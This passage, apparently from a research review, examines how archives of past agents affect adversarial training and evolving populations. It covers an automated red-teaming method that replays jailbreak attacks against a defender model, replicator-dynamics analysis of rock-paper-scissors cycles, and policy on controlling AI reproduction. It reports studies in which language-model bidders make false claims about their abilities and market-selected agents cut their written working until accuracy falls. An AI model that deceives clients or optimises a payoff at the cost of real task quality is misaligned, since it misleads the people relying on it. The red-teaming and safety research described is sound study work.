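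(1 + s)/(2 + s + f).

A new attack starts with one success, which gives an estimate of 2/3. For each attack, the method draws a random success rate from the range that fits its record, and it replays the 32 attacks with the highest draws. An attack with a short record has a wide range, so the method sometimes replays it even if its estimate is modest. At the start of every round, the method shrinks all the counts by 10%, because the defender has changed and old results are less reliable. If an attack goes unused for a long time, its estimate therefore becomes uncertain again and it gets another chance, whereas in OpenAI Five a past version's score could never rise.

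The method also deletes attacks from the archive once the defender resists them. If a new attack fails in its next two replays, its estimated success rate drops to about 2/5, below the cutoff of 0.45, and the method removes it. This saves training time, but the attack is then no longer available for retraining if the defender becomes vulnerable to it again.

To measure forgetting, Yu and colleagues took 4,000 attacks saved around each of three points in training and replayed them against the final defender from the same run. These are the shares that succeeded:

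| When the attack was saved | No archive | Archive, no variety reward | Archive and variety reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 24.5% | 9.4% | 7.3% |
| Step 200 | 20.1% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| Step 300 | 12.8% | 11.7% | 8.1% |

The run without an archive still had the variety reward. Its defender did worst against the oldest attacks, even though they came from a less experienced attacker. With an archive, the oldest attacks were slightly less successful than the newest. Each run produced its own attacks, so the columns do not compare defenders on identical tests, but the reversed trend within the first column is strong evidence of forgetting.

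The archive also helped on a separate benchmark of harmful requests, but the size of the benefit depended on the attacker. All four versions below used the same grid of strategies, and the figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| | No archive | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for variety | 19.3% | 15.0% |
| Reward for variety | 16.0% | 6.8% |

The archive lowered the success rate by 4.3 percentage points without the variety reward and by 9.2 points with it. When Yu and colleagues added an archive to a *MAGIC*-style attacker without the grid, the rate fell by only 2 points from *MAGIC*'s published result. An archive seems much more useful when it contains varied attacks, as AlphaStar's was when it contained exploiters. But each version had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

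Removing the archive from the full system also made the defender less helpful. It answered 90% of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, compared with 94% for the full system.

The full system's defender was still far from secure against outside attacks. In Yu and colleagues' tests, attackers from earlier rounds succeeded at most 1.9% of the time against later defenders. But when they used an outside attack method that spreads a request over several turns of conversation and tries ten strategies per request, at least one strategy worked for 79.1% of the requests, compared with 85.4% for *MAGIC* and 94.9% for the original model.

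## What can archived ancestors stabilise in a population under selection?

Archived ancestors can steady a population that cycles through strategies, but the effect depends on their role. In rock-paper-scissors, an archive with equal numbers of each strategy slows the cycle if its members serve as test opponents, but the swings stay as large as before. The swings shrink if some ancestors return to the population and reproduce, and grow if agents compete against a running average of the recent past. Test opponents also have no influence on traits that don't affect the score. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an archive of ancestors steadies a population of language-model agents.

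### How selection makes a population cycle

A single learner changes its own policy. Under selection, every agent can stay the same while the numbers of each kind change. Imagine a large population in which each agent always plays rock, always paper or always scissors. Agents meet at random, and those that score above average leave more copies. The replicator equation describes how the share xᵢ of strategy i changes:

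dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

Here A is the payoff matrix and x is the list of shares. The term in brackets is a strategy's payoff minus the average, as in PSRO's projected replicator dynamics, but here a single population plays against itself. If a strategy scores 0.1 above average, its share grows by about 10% per unit of time.

In a symmetric zero-sum game the average payoff, xᵀAx, is always zero, because every win is another agent's loss. If r, p and s are the shares of rock, paper and scissors, the equation becomes

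dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r).

Suppose half the population plays rock, a quarter plays paper and a quarter plays scissors. Paper grows at the expense of scissors, and then rock declines as paper spreads. Scissors recovers once paper is common, which lets rock recover. The three growth rates always add up to zero, so the product of the three shares, r × p × s, never changes (Mobilia, 2009, *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*). The product is largest at the even mixture, so a population that starts anywhere else circles that mixture on a closed loop. In this example, each share swings between 19% and 50% forever.

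Over a full lap, each strategy's share of the population averages exactly a third. Rock's share ends the lap where it began, so its average growth rate is zero, and scissors and paper must be equally common on average. The same argument applies to paper and scissors. Snapshots of the population saved at regular intervals over a lap therefore make a balanced archive, even if the population itself was never balanced.

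The closed loop depends on exact conditions. According to *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026), the population settles at the even mixture if the reward for a win is larger than the penalty for a loss. If the penalty is larger, the population approaches a cycle in which each strategy in turn almost takes over. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note that the population also moves away from equilibrium if time advances in steps, as with separate generations. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates two of the three strategies.

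### Three roles for an ancestor

This table shows original calculations for small departures from the even mixture. The running average moves towards the current population at a rate of 1 per unit of time.

| Use of ancestors | Time per lap | Size of the swings after one lap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | Unchanged |
| Half of games against a balanced archive, sampled evenly | 21.8 | Unchanged |
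| Half of games against a balanced archive, favouring ancestors that beat the population | 21.8 | 3% of original |
| Half of games against a running average of the recent past | 12.4 | 3.5 times as large |
| 5% of the population replaced per unit of time from a balanced archive | 10.9 | 58% of original |

One formula explains the cases in which ancestors serve as opponents. Let e be the share of games that each agent plays against the archive, and let q be the mixture of strategies in those games. Against any opponent, the payoffs of rock, paper and scissors add up to zero. Adding the three growth rates therefore gives

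d ln(rps)/dt = −3e × xᵀAq,

where xᵀAq is the population's average payoff against the archive. When the population beats its ancestors on average, the product falls and the population moves away from the even mixture. It moves closer only when it loses to them.

### Ancestors as test opponents

Every strategy scores zero on average against a balanced archive, so those games give selection nothing to act on. The equation becomes

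dxᵢ/dt = (1 − e)xᵢ(Ax)ᵢ.

The population follows the same loop at 1 − e times the speed. When half of all games are against the archive, each lap takes twice as long, but the swings never shrink.

An unbalanced archive can stop the cycle by favouring a weak strategy. Suppose half of all games are against snapshots that play rock, and the population consists entirely of paper. Each agent draws with the others and beats the archive, earning 0.5 on average. A newcomer that plays scissors beats every other agent in the population but loses every game against the archive, so it averages 0 and paper remains stable.

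If more than a third of games are against archived rock, paper outscores scissors whatever the population's mix, so scissors dies out and paper takes over. With a smaller share, the population cycles around a mixture shifted away from equal thirds. If a fifth of games are against archived rock, for example, that mixture is 17% rock and 42% each of paper and scissors.

Choosing opponents by difficulty changes the result for a balanced archive. Under AlphaStar's f_hard rule with p = 1, counting a draw as half a win, the probability of facing archived strategy i is

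qᵢ = [1 + (Ax)ᵢ]/3.

Then a living agent that plays strategy i scores 1/3 − xᵢ on average against the archive. Rarer strategies score higher, so the population moves towards the even mixture from any starting point that includes all three. Near that mixture, the swings shrink at a rate of e/3.

This works only if the whole population's results determine which ancestors appear. If each agent instead faced the ancestors it found hardest to beat, rock players would mostly meet paper, paper players would mostly meet scissors, and scissors players would mostly meet rock. All three would score −2/3 against the archive, and the swings would not shrink.

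### A running average of the recent past

A designer might keep only recent ancestors, for instance by replacing the oldest snapshots as new ones arrive. Let y be a running average of the population that follows it at rate a:

dy/dt = a(x − y).

If agents play a share e of their games against y, small departures from the even mixture grow or shrink at a rate given by the real part of λ, where

λ² + [a − i(1 − e)/√3]λ − ia/√3 = 0.

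One solution has a positive real part for every positive e and a, so the swings grow for any memory length. With e = 0.5 and a = 1, they double about every seven units of time. The population keeps moving towards strategies that beat its recent past, and the formula above shows that winning against that past drives it outwards. A single learner in the disc game spiralled outwards for the same reason.

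Keeping all past agents in the archive with equal weights slows the growth of small swings but does not reverse it. When agents play half of their games against this archive, the swings grow roughly in proportion to time.

*Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (2017) supports part of this result. It shows that in two-strategy games whose mixed equilibrium is stable without delay, the population can oscillate permanently once the average delay is long enough. The mixed equilibrium of zero-sum rock-paper-scissors does not have this stability, so even a short delay pushes the population away from it.

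Stability also depends on the type of delay. *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay* compares two models. In the first, agents imitate successful strategies using old information, and a long delay can destabilise the mixture. The second has a biological type of delay, and the mixture stays stable however long the delay is.

### Ancestors that reproduce

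Ancestors can also rejoin the population. Suppose archived agents replace randomly chosen members at rate m, and the archive is balanced. The equation becomes

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Ax)ᵢ + m(1/3 − xᵢ).

The new term adds to rare strategies and takes from common ones. The product r × p × s now rises until all three shares are equal, and small swings shrink at rate m. With m = 0.05, they halve about every 14 units of time.

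Biologists have studied the same equation as a model of mutation. In Mobilia's version, each strategy turns into each of the other two at rate μ, which adds the term μ(1 − 3xᵢ). This equals the return term when m = 3μ, and Mobilia's formula for the zero-sum game gives the same rate of decay.

Mobilia also considered games in which a win earns 1 and a loss costs ε. If ε is greater than 1, the return of ancestors has to overcome the game's own tendency to spiral outwards, which requires

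m > (ε − 1)/6.

For ε = 1.225, the threshold is 0.0375. In Mobilia's examples, converted to return rates, the population settles at m = 0.06 and oscillates permanently at m = 0.03. At m = 0.003, each strategy in turn almost takes over. *Demographic noise slows down cycles of dominance* (2017) gives an equivalent threshold.

Returning agents from an unbalanced archive still damps the cycle, but the population settles at a different mixture. If all returning agents play rock and m is 0.05, that mixture is 33% rock, 38% paper and 28% scissors. The agents that beat the returning ancestors benefit most. If m is above a third, scissors disappears. Returning rock players have a much milder effect than rock-playing test opponents, which can leave nothing but paper.

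Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, analysed an equivalent case in which two strategies mutate into the third. Depending on the payoffs and the mutation rate, all three strategies coexisted steadily, the population cycled permanently, or one strategy died out. In every pattern of mutation they examined, permanent cycles could occur with payoffs arbitrarily close to zero-sum if mutation was rare enough. A rate of returning ancestors to the population that works in one game may therefore be too low in a slightly different one.

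In a finite population, chance keeps some irregular oscillation going even when the equation predicts a steady mixture. Returning ancestors can also restore a strategy that has died out, which test opponents cannot do because selection has no living agent of that kind left to copy. The AlphaStar league did something related when it reset its exploiters to the supervised agent.

### Traits that the score ignores

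Selection acts only on differences in payoff. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that if two types of agent earn the same payoff against every opponent, the ratio between them stays constant under the replicator equation. Suppose some agents that play paper report their results honestly and others do not, but reporting has no effect on the score. Adding an archive of opponents then favours neither type. In a finite population, chance can eliminate the honest agents even if the mix of rock, paper and scissors remains steady.

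Returning ancestors bring their other traits with them. Suppose all archived agents are honest, honesty lowers an agent's score by c, and honesty is equally common among all three strategies. If h is the honest share of the population, then

dh/dt = (1 − h)(m − ch).

The archive keeps honesty in the population, but selection still determines how common it is. If honesty's selective disadvantage, c, is no greater than the return rate, m, everyone eventually becomes honest. If c is larger, the honest share settles at m/c. With m at 0.05, that share is half when c is 0.1 and a tenth when c is 0.5.

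The same process also preserves flaws. If 20% of the archived agents have a flaw that does not affect the score, the flaw settles at 20% of the population. If the flaw lowers the score by 0.1 and m = 0.05, it settles at about 7%, whereas selection alone would eventually remove it. Designers therefore need to screen ancestors for anything the score does not measure before letting them reproduce.

An experiment with language models shows why an ancestor may not be a safe reference. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models compete for contracts by describing their services to a simulated client. Another model, which knew each bidder's true abilities, checked the claims afterwards without affecting who won. Even before the agents revised their strategies, and without permission to deceive, they made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-turn sessions,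 so bringing back these early versions would not have restored honest bidding.

Archived agents also go out of date when tasks or tools change. A coding agent that expects an old version of a programming interface may fail even if its strategy is good. It then becomes too easy to beat as an opponent, and if it is returned to the population it leaves few descendants, so the effective rate of return falls. Developers can fix this by updating the agent's tools, as OpenAI did for its older Dota 2 agents, but the updated agent may no longer behave like the original.

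### Selection among deployed AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes selection at two levels. Training adjusts an individual system, while choices by developers, users and regulators affect which systems people copy, replace or ban. Competition among agents could favour traits such as deception and aggression, particularly if selection rewards relative rather than absolute performance. The report recommends using evolutionary game theory to study these pressures and testing agents with varied partners and opponents.

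It also suggests that regulators could require pauses or "reversions to previous strategies" when a system of interacting agents crosses a safety threshold. This proposal is untested and is modelled on the suspension of trading during the 2010 stock market crash. Restoring an earlier snapshot of the whole rock-paper-scissors population would give people time to change the rules, but the population would repeat the same cycle unless they did.

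Any planned use of ancestors also requires control over which agents reproduce. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" settings, where people control selection, from open "ecosystem" settings. A breeder can choose the archive and how often to return agents from it to the population. In an ecosystem, many companies and users decide separately which agents to copy, so nobody sets that rate. Rana and Singh propose assessing whether a deployed system can replicate, pass on traits and undergo selection, so that regulators know when controls are needed.

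The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that warnings about uncontrolled AI evolution overstate how near it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, they want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

### Experiments with evolving language-model agents

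In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put populations of 20 agents under selection for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. They solved arithmetic problems and earned 100 units of currency for each answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a modified copy of one of the five most profitable survivors replaced it. The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback.

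In one market, where a wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a short piece of text) cost 1 unit. Agents adapted by writing less, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because the model needs to write out its working to get these problems right. Each market was run ten times.

An archive judged by the same payments would not have prevented this decline. In the token market, first-round agents used an average of 309 tokens and lost 209 units per round, while final-round agents used an average of 160 and lost 60. At those rates, a first-round agent would go bankrupt in its fifth round and a final-round agent in its seventeenth. The later agents had improved on their ancestors by the market's standard, so detecting the problem would require measuring accuracy separately.

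A third condition had no payments and replaced two randomly chosen agents per round. After 25 rounds, the populations descended from an average of 6.7 of their 20 founders, so ancestry can narrow quickly even without selection. In the token market the average was 1.3, and in eight of the ten runs every agent descended from a single founder. An archive could have restored the lost instructions, but Pilgrim and colleagues did not test one.

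*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published comparison to returning ancestors. It simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played games that set individual gain against group welfare. Each user had one of three language models and told it to be either collective or selfish. For each game and each combination of model and attitude, the model had written 512 strategies in advance. Users tended to copy the choices of peers with higher payoffs, but in each generation, a user's model and attitude each had a 0.25% chance of switching to a random alternative.

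These switches kept reintroducing choices that had become rare, much as a returning ancestor would. After 2,000 generations, the average results were:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
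| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. In large groups, selfish users dominated and welfare was low in every game, although collective strategies never disappeared permanently. Small groups did better in part because a group of only cooperators could earn enough for others to copy it. Willis and colleagues did not vary the switching rate to see whether more frequent returns would help. Their fixed pool of strategies was also not an archive of past members.

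Some systems keep ancestors and let them reproduce. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presents a coding agent that modifies its own code. The system saves new agents in an archive and chooses parents from the whole archive, so an old version can start a new branch. The agent cannot change the rules for keeping ancestors and choosing parents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) follows the same pattern and also keeps a pool of failed tasks to guide later changes. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes the success of an agent's descendants into account.

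These systems keep an archive to explore more designs. Their agents are scored on set programming tasks instead of competing with one another, so there is no rock-paper-scissors cycle to dampen. *Digital Red Queen* had both competition and an archive, but it evolved short programs written by a fixed language model.

Testing whether ancestors stabilise language-model agents would require competing populations that are identical except for their use of an archive. Pilgrim and colleagues' market could provide a starting point if the agents competed directly and some replacements came from earlier rounds. The experiment would also need a measure of behaviour that does not affect which agents survive.
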